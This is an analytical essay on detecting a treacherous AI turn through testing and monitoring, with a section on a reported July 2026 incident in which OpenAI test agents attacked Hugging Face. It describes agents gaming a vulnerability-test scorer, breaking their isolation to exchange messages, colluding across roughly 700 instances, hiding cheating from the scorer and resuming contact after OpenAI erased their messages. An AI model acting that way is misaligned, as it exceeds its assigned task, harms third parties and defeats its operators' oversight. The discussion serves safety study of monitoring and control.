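If a treacherous AI behaves exactly like a loyal one until it betrays its operators, no number of clean tests changes the odds that an AI is treacherous. If it instead has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a revealing mistake in each test, and a loyal AI never makes one, then 1,000 clean tests multiply those odds by about 0.37. Someone who started with a 10% probability of treachery should then lower it to about 4%.

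Bradley acknowledges that a perfectly hidden turn may be possible. He cites the philosopher John Danaher's point that, by this reasoning, a malicious superintelligence could already exist and be concealing itself. Bradley sets this possibility aside because developers can't build practical tools around it. That is a reasonable way to choose a research project, but it doesn't make a hidden turn less likely. A plan that doesn't show in the AI's behaviour would still exist somewhere in its computation, and researchers who could interpret that computation might detect it.

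Bradley's objection to risk management also applies to the model, because a monitoring system is a countermeasure and a superintelligence could work against it. He replies that operators should intervene when the AI first turns hostile, while people can still stop it. This requires the AI to turn hostile before it is too powerful to stop, and the operators to react quickly enough. He admits that an AI might develop too fast for them, and that there may be no safe way to restart it after an intervention.

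### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, as Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The attack gives some evidence of how AI systems behave when safeguards block them. OpenAI later gave outside investigators from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research access to transcripts of what its agents had done.

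METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a test in which each had to exploit a particular software flaw, and a program scored the results. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the scorer.

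According to METR, the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The agents hoped to find useful information in Hugging Face's data. They did not need the attack to pass, because they already had answers that would have passed, but they wrongly believed the scorer would reject them.

This was intentional behaviour in the sense that matters to Bradley. The agents pursued a goal, divided up the work and continued although they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. One agent, however, refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Some agents also tried to hide their cheating from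 the scorer, although Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

The motive would have been hard to anticipate in an adversarial risk analysis. A defender might have considered attackers who wanted money, secrets or damage, but probably not one that wanted to know how a test was scored. An analysis that left out this motive would have predicted the wrong targets, even with a correct model of how the agents made decisions.

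The incident also provides a rough test of Bradley's monitoring. On 4 July, before the attack, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some of its tests, erased the messages that agents had left for one another and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were communicating again by the next day. The unusual load on the computers had led OpenAI to a technical weakness, but it didn't show what the agents were trying to do or stop them from trying again.

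Harding's approach looks more promising here if the monitor reads text instead of measuring power use. The agents' messages and written reasoning showed them planning to cheat more than two days before hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Anyone who read this text in time would have had a warning. Such warnings depend on agents continuing to write down their plans in a form that people can understand.

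The agents weren't superintelligent, and the incident wasn't a treacherous turn as Bostrom describes it. Their aim came from the test they were taking, and there is no evidence that they had cooperated to gain power later. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, another investigator called the incident a "major warning shot". One reader proposed a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. The two views are compatible, since the "malicious" superintelligence that Bradley fears would also do harm while pursuing some other goal.

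METR didn't investigate the more important question of whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. It also had to rely heavily on one of the two models involved in the attack to analyse the transcripts, and it couldn't rule out that this model had misled the investigators. They had no access to the other model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

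METR says that to find the causes, independent researchers would need to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed.
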